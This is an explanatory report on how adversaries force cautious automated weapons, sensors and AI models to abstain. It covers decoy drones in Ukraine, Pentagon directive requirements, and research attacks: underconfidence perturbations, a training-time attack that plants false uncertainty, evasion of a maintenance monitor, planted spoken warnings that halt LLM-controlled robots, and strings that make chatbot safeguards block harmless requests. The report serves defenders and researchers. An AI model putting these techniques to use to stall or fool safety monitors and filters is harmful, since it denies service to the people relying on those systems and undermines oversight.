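# How Adversaries Trigger Abstention to Paralyse Cautious Automated Weapons and Sensors, and How Defenders Can Respond

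## What abstention is and why weapons and sensors are built to do it

Abstention is a system's choice to withhold a decision. Automated weapons and sensors classify what they detect (such as hostile drones, friendly drones, birds and lorries), and many hold fire, stop or pass the case to a person when the classification is uncertain. This caution protects civilians and friendly troops from a machine's mistakes, but an enemy who can make the inputs ambiguous can stop the system without destroying it or tricking it into a wrong decision. An abstention caused this way is a forced abstention.

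Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, sketched such a case for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point. A loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive on, is flying within limits that a commander has approved. Its radio link drops and its satellite navigation becomes unreliable. Smoke, electronic attack or decoys (objects or signals that imitate something else to make the enemy react) degrade its sensor data. As its designers intended, the software then narrows the actions the munition may take without fresh human input, and the munition does not attack. The interference protects the target for as long as it lasts, without anyone shooting the munition down.

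### From a sensor reading to three outcomes

The doubt comes from a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Engineers usually build one by training a model on labelled examples. Suppose a radar is following a small object in the air. Signal processing turns the echoes into a track, a running record of the object's position and speed, and attaches measurements such as echo strength and the flicker of rotor blades. The model combines these measurements into a score between 0 and 1, where values near 1 mean "hostile drone" and values near 0 mean "something else".

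The score does nothing until designers add a rule that turns it into behaviour. A simple rule measures how far the score lies from a clear answer. Write *s* for the score, and let the doubt *d* be the smaller of *s* and 1 − *s*. A score of 0.97 then carries a doubt of 0.03, a score of 0.04 carries a doubt of 0.04, and a score of 0.5 carries the most doubt possible. The abstention threshold *t* is the level of doubt above which the system abstains. With *t* set at 0.1, the rule works out as follows:

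- *s* of 0.9 or more: act (fire, or raise the alarm)
- *s* of 0.1 or less: dismiss
- anything in between: abstain

Lowering *t* widens the middle band and makes the system more cautious. At *t* = 0.02, only scores of at least 0.98 or at most 0.02 lead to a decision. A weapon's designers will usually want more certainty before firing than before dismissing a possible target, so they need two unequal cut-offs, set according to how harmful each kind of error would be.

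Many abstentions are not caused by an enemy. A gull can move much like a quadcopter, and rain can blur an echo. The false abstention rate is the share of unattacked inputs on which the system abstains. "False" means only that no attacker caused the doubt; abstaining on an ambiguous input may still be the right decision. Commanders can plan and staff for this rate. Adversaries can force additional abstentions, and any one of these may look the same as an ordinary abstention.

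Machine learning researchers study the same arrangement as selective prediction, in which a model abstains when its confidence is low. They plot accuracy against coverage, the share of inputs that the model does decide. As coverage falls, accuracy on the remaining inputs should rise, but only if the confidence score ranks the model's mistakes among the most doubtful cases. Calibrating the score means adjusting it so that, for example, the model is right on nine in ten of the cases it scores 0.9. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Toronto, showed why calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors. An adjustment that changes the scores but keeps their order leaves the same cases at the doubtful end, so an operator with time to review the 20 most doubtful cases in an hour would see the same 20 as before.

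### Inputs unlike the training data

A model can also be confident about an object unlike anything in its training data. One that has learned only drones and birds classifies everything as one or the other, and it may return a score of 0.99 for an object that is neither. Out-of-distribution detection is a separate check that flags inputs unlike the training data, whatever their score, so that the system can treat them as doubtful. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) reviewed the techniques for safety engineers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. They start from the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system's makers claim it is safe, and use the example of a car that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign lies outside the domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the training images may include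 too few examples of it. Even a sign that the images cover well can fall into a gap that training left in the model. A useful detector has to catch all three cases, because the model's answer is unreliable in each, though for different reasons.

The data can drift as well. Hodge and colleagues describe covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between inputs and correct labels, p(y|x), stays the same. Their example is a vision model that engineers train on daytime images and then deploy at night, when the objects are the same but contrast and brightness have changed. Blurred cameras, vibrating mounts and heavier fog than the designers planned for have similar effects. In war the objects change too. Ukraine alone fields around 400 types of drone, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies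 (CSIS), so a model trained on last year's types will keep encountering types it wasn't trained on. Any of these shifts can raise the false abstention rate without enemy action, but the enemy can also imitate one. A check that flags images degraded by fog will probably also flag images degraded by smoke, and an operator can't tell from the flag alone whether someone made the smoke deliberately.

### Why designers want it

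Weapons and sensors are built to abstain mainly because some errors are much worse than others. A missile strike on a friendly aircraft cannot be undone, whereas holding fire often just delays the shot by a few seconds. If a system correctly ranks cases by difficulty, abstention also makes its remaining decisions more accurate without a better model, because it hands off the hardest cases.

Oktenli starts from the premise that legal authority belongs to commanders and operators, not to an autonomous weapon. A referral, meaning a case that the system passes to a human operator for decision, returns the choice to the people who hold that authority. Some forces refer every decision to fire. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reported in July 2026 that the Altius drones of the American company Anduril can carry out an entire mission cycle on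 their own, yet an operator reportedly still makes the final call on each engagement. A weapon run this way gets as much human judgement as referral can offer, and it depends entirely on its referral channel, the operators, screens and links that handle referrals.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

In the United States, some of this caution is official policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, requires testing that gives sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame, an area and other constraints consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. A system that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

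The clause contains no confidence level and does not mention classifiers, so designers have to choose their own thresholds, and two manufacturers could choose quite different ones. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system, so a radar or camera that only reports tracks abstains because its designers chose that behaviour. The directive does cover defensive weapons. Operator-supervised systems that engage objects rather than people to protect bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or saturating attacks may skip the senior review that other autonomous weapons need, but the duty to terminate or ask still applies to them.

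The neighbouring clause creates the difficulty for a defender, because it requires the same weapons to function as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Together, the clauses require a weapon to stop when it cannot perform as intended, and to keep performing while an enemy tries to cause that failure. The policy section sets no limit on how often a weapon may stop, although a newer test manual, DoD Manual 5000.101, calls for trials with adversarial inputs and degraded states. Jamming makes it harder to meet both requirements, because the directive's two options are to end the engagement or get operator input, and an enemy who cuts the radio link removes the second.

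The first edition of the Pentagon's directive, which the Federation of American Scientists summarised when it appeared in November 2012, listed jamming, spoofing (sending counterfeit signals) and decoys among the causes of failure, along with human error and faulty code. But it aimed to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements, and the 2023 edition keeps that purpose. A weapon that an enemy has frozen engages nobody, so the harm that concerns a defender here is marginal to the directive's purpose.

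The directive may change soon. CSIS reported that NSPM-11, a national security memorandum President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) confirms the order for an update. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth in a letter that a rapid update could put American and allied troops at risk. He asked what would protect them if the revision compressed testing or curtailed operators' judgement over the use of force. *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, put the 90-day deadline in early September, but no replacement had been made public by the start of December 2026. On the public record, the edition of 25 January 2023 remains in force,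 although the Pentagon could have finished a revision without releasing it.

### Integrity attacks and availability attacks

Computer security distinguishes integrity attacks, which make a system decide wrongly, from availability attacks, which stop it from doing its job. An integrity attack might make a system classify a hostile drone as a bird or a bus as a tank. Abstention is a good defence against integrity attacks, since an altered input that lands in the middle band goes to a person or makes the system hold fire. But the middle band also makes availability attacks possible, because an attacker can deliberately push inputs into it to keep the system from acting.

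The scoring rule above shows why forcing an abstention can be easier than forcing a dismissal. Take a hostile drone that scores 0.97 under a threshold of 0.1. The attacker must bring the score down to 0.1 (a drop of 0.87) to have the drone dismissed, but only below 0.9 (a drop of just over 0.07) to force an abstention. The smaller drop does not necessarily take less effort, because the first few points may be the hardest to shift. But if the attacker can alter the input gradually, the score has to pass through the middle band on its way from "act" to "dismiss", so forcing an abstention never takes more alteration than forcing a dismissal.

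Little has been published on attacks that exploit a model's uncertainty, and that work does not quite match battlefield conditions. Rabanser showed that an attacker can manipulate a model's uncertainty to "hide errors or deny service" while its accuracy stays high. The method, Mirage, interferes with the model's training to induce artificial uncertainty about inputs the attacker selects. An enemy in the field rarely has that access and must work through what the sensors pick up. Accuracy can still mislead in the field, because a defender who checks only whether the system's decisions are correct will not notice that it has stopped making some of them.

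An attack that supplies inputs the system cannot classify with confidence is denial of service by ambiguity. The harm to the defender depends on the fallback, which is whatever the system does while it is abstaining. The system may halt, like the munition over the smoke. It may slow down, because its fallback is to take another look and each look takes time. Or it may overload its operators, because it refers every doubtful input to them and the referrals arrive faster than they can judge them. Delay or overload can have the same effect as a halt if the answer comes too late.

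Oktenli addresses the obvious objection to cautious design, that an enemy who knows about the caution will jam continuously and "create sanctuary". He replies that giving a system full authority on degraded evidence does not defeat the jamming and only permits the system to fire while uncertain. This is a sound reason to keep the caution, but it does not remove the sanctuary, so the defender still has to work out how large a sanctuary the enemy can get and what it would take to create it.

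### A drone-defence post

In an invented example, a post guards a depot against drones with a radar, a classifier, a weapon and one operator. The radar picks up 400 tracks an hour, most of them birds, friendly drones and light aircraft. The classifier settles 95% of them alone and refers the other 5%, or 20 an hour, to the operator. When no enemy is present, all 20 are false abstentions, so the false abstention rate is 5%.

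The operator needs 45 seconds for each referral, so twenty referrals take 15 minutes of each hour. An operator who did nothing else could clear 80 an hour, so in theory the post has three quarters of its human capacity to spare.

Suppose a radar first detects a hostile drone 5 km away, flying towards it at 50 metres a second (180 km an hour). The drone will arrive in 100 seconds. The classifier cannot identify it and immediately refers it to an operator, who takes 45 seconds to decide. By then the drone is 2.75 km away, and the weapon has 55 seconds to stop it. This assumes that the operator was free when the referral came in.

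## How an adversary can provoke an abstention

In the drone-defence example, the classifier referred the decision because it failed to recognise the drone, and the enemy had done nothing to cause that failure. An enemy who wants that delay every time has four main ways to cause it. They differ in how close the enemy must get to the system and how much the enemy must know about its model.

| Route | Access needed | Knowledge needed | Likely harm |
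|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous objects or signals | A way to put something where the sensor will pick it up | A rough idea of what the system tells apart | One hold or referral for each object |
| Noise or jamming | A position within range of the sensor or radio link | The wavelengths the equipment uses | Doubt about everything in view, or no human answer to referrals |
| Inputs unlike the training data | A way to put an unusual object in view | Some idea of what the model has not seen | A referral, or a confident wrong answer |
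| Computed perturbations | Control over the data that reaches the model | The model's internals, or a similar model to practise on | Abstention on most inputs the attacker alters |

Researchers have studied computed perturbations more than other methods, probably because the work needs only a model and a computer. The main experiments used image classifiers, an engine-maintenance program, simulated household robots and the filters around chatbots. None used a weapon or a military sensor, so the success rates show that such attacks can work but give little idea of how often they would work in battle.

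### Ambiguous objects

An attacker can use ambiguous objects to trigger an abstention without access to the system's software. A balloon drifting at the speed of a slow drone gives the classifier evidence for two categories, and a system with an abstention threshold will hold back or refer the decision to a person, as its designers intended. Decoy drones in Ukraine work partly this way, and PlanFuzz, a testing tool for driving software, has found harmless roadside objects that make a car stop.

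Ambiguity causes an abstention only if the system can express doubt, and some modern models do this badly. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested 16 vision-language models, which take in images and respond in ordinary text, on 1,404 pairs of physics videos. In each pair, a single change to one video made the outcome impossible to tell from the video. A model scored well only if it answered the clear version and abstained on the other. The best score was 0.292, which the researchers call poor. Yet a simple classifier that read the models' internal activity could often pick out the unanswerable videos, reaching 0.91 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the models guessed despite having information that they should abstain. An enemy who showed an ambiguous object to a sensor built on such a model would probably cause it to guess rather than halt.

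Developers are trying to change this. *HumblePRM* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a model for matching its stated confidence to what the image supports. A small vision-language model trained this way abstained more often on ambiguous images and stayed about as accurate on clear ones. Careful designers want this behaviour, but it also makes ambiguous objects more useful to an enemy.

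### Noise, jamming and unfamiliar inputs

Noise requires even less knowledge. An adversary can degrade a camera with smoke or a bright lamp without understanding the classifier behind it, and the classifier then becomes uncertain about everything in view. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes a civilian case in which a program that counts people in surveillance video becomes very uncertain in extreme lighting, and the police officers who use it disregard the count. Nobody tampers with the light in this example, but deliberately creating such lighting would have the same effect.

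Jamming a radio link stops the human operator from answering referrals but does not change the classifier's confidence. A system that refers 5% of its tracks gets no answer on those tracks, and one that refers every decision to fire cannot fire.

Presenting an object unlike the training data is a less dependable way to provoke an abstention. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) showed handwritten digits to six image classifiers trained only on animals and vehicles, and measured how well the models' uncertainty separated the digits from familiar pictures. The six scored between 0.60 and 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, so the weakest model's uncertainty was only a slightly better guide than guessing. An adversary who builds an odd-looking drone to cause doubt may therefore get a confident answer, right or wrong.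 A separate out-of-distribution detector is meant to flag such objects, which would make an abstention more likely.

### The underconfidence attack

Computed perturbations need the most access. The attacker makes a small alteration to the data that reaches the model, and uses a computer to find the alteration that does the most damage. When the aim is to raise doubt, Ledda and colleagues call it an underconfidence attack, and they class it as a threat to availability. Write *x* for the input, *U*(*x*) for the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, and δ for the alteration. The attacker looks for the δ that

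maximises *U*(*x* + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ < ε,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the alteration and ε is the limit on it. The attacker need not know the correct answer for *x*, and it doesn't matter whether the model's answer changes. In their medical example, an attacker raises the uncertainty of a program that outlines tumours, and the doctor wastes time rechecking scans that the program had read correctly.

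The 2023 paper that defined the underconfidence attack tested only its opposite, the overconfidence attack, which lowers the uncertainty estimate so that a system accepts inputs it should question. It left the underconfidence attack to future work. But in one of its tests, which pushed images from the correct category towards a wrong one, the models' uncertainty first rose and then fell as the wrong category took over. An attacker who stopped halfway would have carried out an underconfidence attack. The hostile drone's score must likewise cross the middle band on its way from "act" to "dismiss".

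In 2024, Ledda and colleagues ran the missing experiments, attacking 23 image classifiers. Fifteen were trained on small pictures in ten categories and eight on larger pictures in a thousand. For the small pictures, the attack could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is hard to see. Over 150 small steps, it pushed the model's output towards an even split, with 10% for each of the ten categories.

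The researchers measured doubt by entropy, which is 0 when a model puts all its confidence in one category and about 2.3, in natural logarithms, when it splits its confidence evenly over ten. In four of the ten-category models, most images had an entropy near 0.1 before the attack. Afterwards the images fell into two clusters, one still near 0.1 and the other near 1.6, so even an attacker with full knowledge of the model could not substantially raise the entropy of every image. The researchers did not set an abstention threshold, so their results do not give the share of images on which a cautious system would have abstained.

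All 23 models had undergone adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while it learns so that it resists such alterations later. Ledda and colleagues argue that this also protects the uncertainty estimate. With two categories, a model is most uncertain at the boundary between them, and adversarial training teaches it to keep altered inputs away from that boundary. Their proof covers only two categories and assumes an idealised end to training, and the main experiments did not include ordinarily trained models for comparison, so it is unclear how much protection adversarial training gives.

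The protection also has a drawback for a system that abstains. The same proof predicts that adversarially trained models will be less confident on clean inputs, and most of the 23 were. One of the models that the attack moved least was also among the least confident on clean inputs. A defender who installed such a model without resetting the threshold would probably see fewer abstentions forced by attacks but more false abstentions on clean inputs.

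In the field, an enemy rarely controls the numbers that enter the classifier. It would have to provoke the abstention physically, with paint, a reflector or a radio signal that keeps working as distance and angle change. This is easier for someone with access to the model's training, as the Mirage attack showed. *Confidential Guardian* (2025), which presents that attack, is about a dishonest institution that wants an excuse to turn people away. For a weapon, the equivalent would be a compromised supplier.

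### A maintenance monitor that stopped work

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) went further and counted forced abstentions in *ConfGuard*. In their engine maintenance system, one program estimates how many more operating cycles an engine will last, and a language model uses the estimate to order repairs. A monitor between the two checks each estimate against the engine's history.

The check relies on the physical fact that an engine's remaining life cannot rise and cannot fall by more than one cycle per cycle of use. If recent estimates imply that an engine has 80 cycles left, an estimate of 78 passes, but an estimate of 30 fits badly, so the monitor abstains and refers the engine to a human planner. The monitor tolerates small mismatches, and its designers set the tolerance so that, on average, no more than 5% of an undisturbed engine's readings would go to a person. On 100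 simulated test engines, 2.7% of readings did.

The researchers then computed a perturbation of the sensor readings that pushed the estimates as far outside the tolerated range as possible. The monitor abstained on 96.1% of queries. A version that compared each estimate with the last 5 accepted ones instead of the last 30 abstained on 98.8%. The system ordered no wrong repairs, but it referred almost every decision to a planner. Arunkumar and colleagues assume that each referral takes a planner 30 minutes. At that rate, 100 decisions would take about 48 hours of planners' time under attack, compared with less than an hour and a half without one.

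The mathematical proof of the 5% limit on false abstentions assumes that engines in service are exchangeable with the engines used to set the tolerance, meaning roughly that each new engine is one more draw from the same population. Altered readings do not come from that population, so the limit gave no protection against them. The proof is correct, but it does not cover forced abstentions. Any threshold tuned on ordinary data has the same gap, however carefully designers tune it.

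The monitor's main strength is that it abstains exactly when an attack shifts an estimate by more than a known margin. This also helps an attacker who wants an abstention, because they only have to exceed the margin, while an attacker who wants a wrong repair order must stay within it. Exceeding it was easy here, because the monitor tolerated sudden drops of roughly 20 cycles and the attack could typically lower an estimate by 67.

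A better detector would not have helped. The researchers also tested a standard out-of-distribution detector against a perturbation designed to cause wrong repair orders. The detector abstained on every altered reading, which is a perfect score for a defence against integrity attacks, but the same abstentions would have let an attacker who only wanted to stop the system succeed.

These results come from simulated engine data and assume an attacker who could change the readings directly. The researchers proposed no defence. They also found a separate weakness, that an attacker can shift the monitor's reference in small steps without triggering the monitor. The most important limit for weapons is that, as the researchers acknowledge, the physical check does not transfer to classifiers. No law of physics prevents a drone classifier's score from changing, so the 96.1% figure cannot be used as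 an estimate for drone classifiers. The finding that a guarantee based on clean data fails under attack does apply to them.

### Robots that stop for false warnings

Forcing an abstention can take much less skill. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) simulated a household robot controlled by a vision-language model. At each step, the model received a picture of a room, a task and a transcript of the robot's microphone audio, then chose one of 25 actions. The attacker forced abstentions by adding a few words of plausible safety warning to the transcript, which a hidden loudspeaker might do in a real building. This required no knowledge of the model and no computation.

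The researchers tested four models, from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and the Chinese research group OpenGVLab. With the most effective phrases, Google's Gemini-3-Flash stopped in 74.2% of trials after a single warning and in 98.3% after three different warnings, the highest stop rate in the tests. Across all 15 phrases, models without a defence stopped in 9.6% to 40.4% of trials, compared with fewer than 0.5% when there was no warning.

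Several different warnings generally worked better than the same one repeated. Steinberg and Gal hypothesise that the models treat separate warnings as independent evidence of one emergency. That would be sensible, since safety engineers want a machine to give more weight to two agreeing sensors than to one, but the model cannot tell from a transcript that both warnings came from the same loudspeaker.

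The study's most useful results for a defender come from its tests of ways to stop the attack. The researchers wrote seven sets of standing instructions for the models. The baseline treated the audio as trustworthy, and the others included orders to distrust all audio, to obey only registered voices, to wait for several signals, or to check a warning against the camera image. Against the five most effective phrases, models with the baseline instructions stopped in 67.6% of trials on average. The order to distrust audio cut this to 11.7%, and the order to wait for several signals to 9.1%. The order to obey only registered voices cut it only to 57.8%, because a model that receives text has no voice to check.

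Telling the models to distrust audio reduced false stops, but all four then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B stopped in only 10% of trials but was disrupted in 98%, mostly because it kept acknowledging the warning instead of continuing its task. It often stalled without any attack, and the attack added 31.5 percentage points to its disruption rate. Gemini-3-Flash was disrupted in any way in only 5% of trials, so the defence did restore its availability, but a robot using it would ignore someone shouting a real warning.

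The trade-off arises because the model sees only the words of a warning, which are the same whether the warning is true or false. No instruction about the words can separate the two. The model would need other evidence, such as a temperature reading from the motor or a voice check before transcription. Steinberg and Gal recommend such checks but did not test any. They also did not use a physical robot or play sound into a microphone.

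A weapon that takes no spoken input does not have this weakness, but one that accepts warnings about friendly troops over a link without checking the sender might have a similar one. Words may work better than ambiguous scenes against models of this type, since Pramono and colleagues found that these models noticed an impossibility stated in text about four times as readily as missing visual evidence. Computed images can also halt robots. FreezeVLA, an earlier attack that Steinberg and Gal cite, paralysed them in 76.2% of attempts, but the attacker had to optimise each image.

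### Tripping the filters around language models

The best evidence on how much an attacker's knowledge matters comes from chatbots. Many chatbot services run a safeguard, often a second model that labels each request safe or unsafe and blocks the unsafe ones. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, made safeguards block harmless requests by adding a short string of text to each one. The attacker must first get the string into the user's software, for example by tricking the user into downloading a corrupted template.

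With access to the safeguard's internals, Zhang and colleagues computed strings of about 30 characters that made Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, block over 97% of harmless requests. When they could only submit strings and watch the response, they still got up to 86.6% of requests blocked on Llama Guard 3, but no more than 15.5% on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Strings computed on Llama Guard 3 got 0.7% of requests blocked on GPT-4o. They suggest, but did not test, that GPT-4o's stronger reasoning protected it. These models are now old, so the exact rates are mostly of historical interest.

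The gap between those figures is a reason to keep a weapon's model secret. An enemy who captured a munition and extracted its classifier would have the same advantage as the attacker who had access to the model's internals. An enemy without a captured munition could still fly drones at a post and watch how it reacts, but would lose a drone in each trial, and the post's reaction may be hard to see from outside.

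Two existing defences made the computed strings less successful, but the safeguard then caught fewer than 30% of the requests it was meant to block. The robots showed the same trade-off. A filter can also fail by being slow. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that planted text could keep a checking model reasoning and slow an agent by up to 148 times. A defender who sets a time limit must then either let unchecked actions through or block them for everyone.

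### Whether the defender would notice

Arunkumar and colleagues give the best argument for not worrying too much about forced abstention, which they call "loud". An attacker who causes a wrong decision may stay hidden for months, but one who sends almost every case to a person reveals the attack. A jump in abstentions from 2.7% to 96.1% of cases would be hard to miss. Jamming also gives away the transmitter's position.

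The argument works for an attacker who wants to stop everything, but an enemy may want to delay only a few decisions. Suppose five hostile drones arrive within an hour at the post that refers 20 of its 400 tracks an hour, and each has been altered just enough to land in the middle band. Referrals rise to 25. If ordinary referrals arrive independently of one another, about one hour in six will bring 25 or more with no enemy present. The count would therefore not alert the operator, and each drone would gain its 45 seconds.

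Some attacks are designed to be harder to detect. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) includes one that gives each input a randomly chosen confidence. In theory it does less damage than an attack that lowers the model's confidence in its correct answers and raises it in its mistakes, but the pattern of scores looks more natural. The attack that made the robot keep acknowledging warnings was also harder to spot than one that made it freeze, because the robot still appeared to be working.

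Detecting the attack does not end it either. For example, recognising that the enemy laid the smoke does not help a loitering munition see through it.

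## What decoys, jamming and false alarms have done in the field

The smoke around Oktenli's loitering munition hides a target, whereas a decoy gives the defender an extra object to assess. The defender can shoot at it and perhaps waste an interceptor, hold fire and risk a hit, or refer it to an operator, who spends time on it while it keeps flying.

Which of these losses the defender takes depends partly on the abstention threshold and partly on the question the classifier answers. Suppose the post at the depot uses a threshold of 0.1, and 60% of the approaching drones are armed while 40% are unarmed copies that the radar cannot tell apart from them. A classifier that answers "is this a hostile drone?" can score them all near 1, because the copies are hostile drones too. The post then shoots at everything, and four interceptors in ten hit a copy.

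If decoys look the same as armed drones on radar, a classifier that answers "is this drone armed?" can only use the share of drones that are armed, so if its scores are well calibrated it gives every drone 0.6. The doubt is 0.4, four times the threshold, and the post abstains on all of them, including the armed ones. Referring the decision to an operator doesn't help, because the operator sees the same radar track. The commander could raise the threshold to 0.4, but then the post would shoot at everything again. When the decoys are good enough copies, changing the threshold can only make the post shoot at all of the drones or none.

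### Russia's unarmed drones

Russia has presented Ukraine with this choice on a very large scale. *Operation False Target*, a November 2024 Associated Press investigation, traced the plan to late 2022, citing an anonymous person familiar with Russian drone production. The plan was to launch armed drones together with dozens of decoys, some stuffed with rags or foam, to create "a feeling of complete uncertainty for the enemy". The armed drone is the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia builds under the name Geran at a factory in Tatarstan that also makes the decoys.

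The two main decoys are the Gerbera, a small delta-winged drone made of foam and plywood, and the Parodiya, a simpler imitator. Both are smaller or flimsier than a Shahed, so on their own they would return a weaker radar echo. A Luneburg lens corrects this by bending incoming radar waves so that they converge on the far side of a ball, where a metal coating sends them back towards the radar. CAPSS (2025), an Indian research centre on air power, describes a 3D-printed version wrapped in foil. In early 2023, Russia had tried hanging radar reflectors from balloons, but according to Covert Shores' *Ukraine Decoy UAV*, those tactics did not appear to have worked. A Gerbera probably imitates a Shahed better than a balloon does on a radar that measures movement as well as size, because it flies its own course at its own speed instead of drifting with the wind.

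CAPSS put the price of a Gerbera decoy at about $10,000, roughly a tenth of the price of a Shahed. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* (2026) gave $2,000 to $3,000, against $50,000 to $70,000 for a Shahed. On either estimate, Russia can send several decoys for the price of one armed drone.

The decoys' share of launches has fallen somewhat since the campaign began. In late 2024, Associated Press sources said decoys made up more than half of the drones. Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian Air Force's spokesman, put the share at half in February 2025 (Romanenko, 2025, *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*) and at 40% by October 2025 (Ukrinform, *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*). Frontliner put it at 35% to 40% for large attacks in mid-2026. But Russia planned to build about 60,000 attack drones and 50,000 decoys during 2026, which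 would bring the share back to nearly half if it launched them all.

The armed share of drones varies widely around these averages from raid to raid. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, used official Ukrainian counts for the Institute for Science and International Security. In small, targeted attacks, up to 80% of the drones were armed. On the night of 5 December 2025, about 300 of 653 were armed, or 46%. The classifier that scored every drone 0.6 would have been wrong about the armed share on both kinds of night, and Russia chooses that share.

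### Why Ukraine does not ignore the decoys

Ukrainian forces largely treat every decoy as if it were armed. "For us, it's just a point on the radar", Ihnat told the Associated Press, adding that the Air Force had to jam each one or fire at it. A soldier who shoots drones down with portable missiles said that crews learn whether they have hit a decoy or an armed drone only once it is on the ground. Frontliner reported in 2026 that air defences still could not tell the two apart.

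A rough calculation shows why shooting at everything can be sensible. Suppose an interceptor never misses and a drone has a 60% chance of being armed. Shooting is worth the money if the damage an armed drone would do exceeds the interceptor's price divided by 0.6. A Patriot PAC-3 missile costs about $5 million, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day*, so the damage would have to exceed $8.3 million. The Sting, a Ukrainian drone that hunts other drones, costs about $2,500, so the break-even damage is only about $4,200. Almost any hit by a Shahed's usual 50 kg warhead would do more damage than that. The calculation leaves out lives, missed shots and the danger of running out of interceptors, but it shows why a defender with cheap interceptors has less need to tell armed drones from decoys.

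Russia has also made it more dangerous to ignore decoys by arming some of them. Anokhin noted that some carried small munitions, although their main purpose was still to distract and exhaust the defences. In May 2026, *Ukrainian P1-SUN interceptor drones record first-ever shootdown of Russian UAVs* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2026) reported on video of Gerberas carrying small attack drones on their backs. The video came from SkyFall, the maker of the interceptors that filmed them. In November, Ukrainian military intelligence described an enlarged Gerbera-2 with a warhead of up to 25 kg and a range of up to 1,200 km, as reported by Mukhina (2026) in *HUR*. A classifier that could identify every Gerbera would have been very useful in 2024, but by late 2026 its operators could no longer safely ignore the drones it identified.

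Russia has fitted real air-to-air missiles to some Shaheds, which threatens the aircraft that hunt them, and dummy missiles to others. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronics expert, said in Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* that many interceptor units would all try to destroy such an "important" target. The dummy changes which targets defenders shoot first, even if nobody hesitates.

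### How the response changed

Ukraine responded mainly by making interception cheaper. RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine’s Air Defences* reports that Ukraine was using up expensive missiles against Shaheds at an unsustainable rate, which prompted a search for cheap alternatives. That finding concerns armed drones, so decoys worsened an existing shortage rather than creating it. The most important result of the search was interceptor drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) found that interceptors flew nearly 55% more combat sorties in March 2026 than in February and had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May.

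Russia then switched to faster drones. Harasym and colleagues counted about 350 jet-powered drones launched in June and about 1,500 in July. Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*, calculated that Ukraine's interception rate for long-range drones fell from 90.1% in June to 86.8% in July, resulting in 160 additional hits, and attributed the fall mainly to the faster models. The rate has not recovered for jets. In the last week of November, Ukraine shot down 77% of them and neutralised 91% of other drones, according to General Staff figures in Vivdych (2026), *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. The two percentages may not be fully comparable, because a jammed drone can count as neutralised without being shot down.

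Speed hurts a cautious defence differently from decoys. Frontliner gives the jets' top speed as 500 km an hour. At the post in the example, a drone at that speed covers the last 5 km in 36 seconds, but the operator needs 45 seconds to judge a referral. Every referral of a jet would therefore end after the drone had arrived, however few there were. Russia's mix of drones also changes from day to day. In Ukrinform's *Росія запускає до 200 ударних дронів щоночі та понад 100 вдень* (2026), Ihnat said that jets made up as much as 95% of the drones on some days and ordinary Shaheds as much as 90% on others. A referral channel sized for one kind of day would be badly sized for the other.

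### Drained interceptors, not frozen machines

There is good evidence from Ukraine that decoys draw fire, but little evidence that they make automated systems abstain. Crews make the decision themselves and mostly choose to shoot.

The published figures make it hard to prove that decoys let more armed drones through. If decoys worked mainly by overwhelming the defenders, larger raids should have higher hit rates, but Anokhin found the reverse. In some attacks of 100 to 200 drones a day, between 40% and 50% of all drones hit something. On 26 December 2025, when Russia launched 519, only 25 did, or 4.8%. However, larger raids tend to fly deeper into Ukraine, which gives defenders more time, while smaller ones often strike near the front line. Anokhin also argues that Russia launches large raids chiefly to exhaust the defences so that missiles, which cost far more, can get through. If so, the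 benefit to Russia would appear in the missiles' hit rate rather than the drones'.

Decoys inflate the interception rate, a figure that a defender is likely to rely on, because shooting one down counts as a success but protects nothing. In December 2025, 17% of all the drones Russia launched hit a target, so Ukraine could say that it had stopped 83%. Only about 60% of those drones were armed. If the armed drones made all of the hits, 29% of them got through and Ukraine stopped 71%. Decoys would also inflate the results of an automated system if its makers reported how many tracks it handled correctly.

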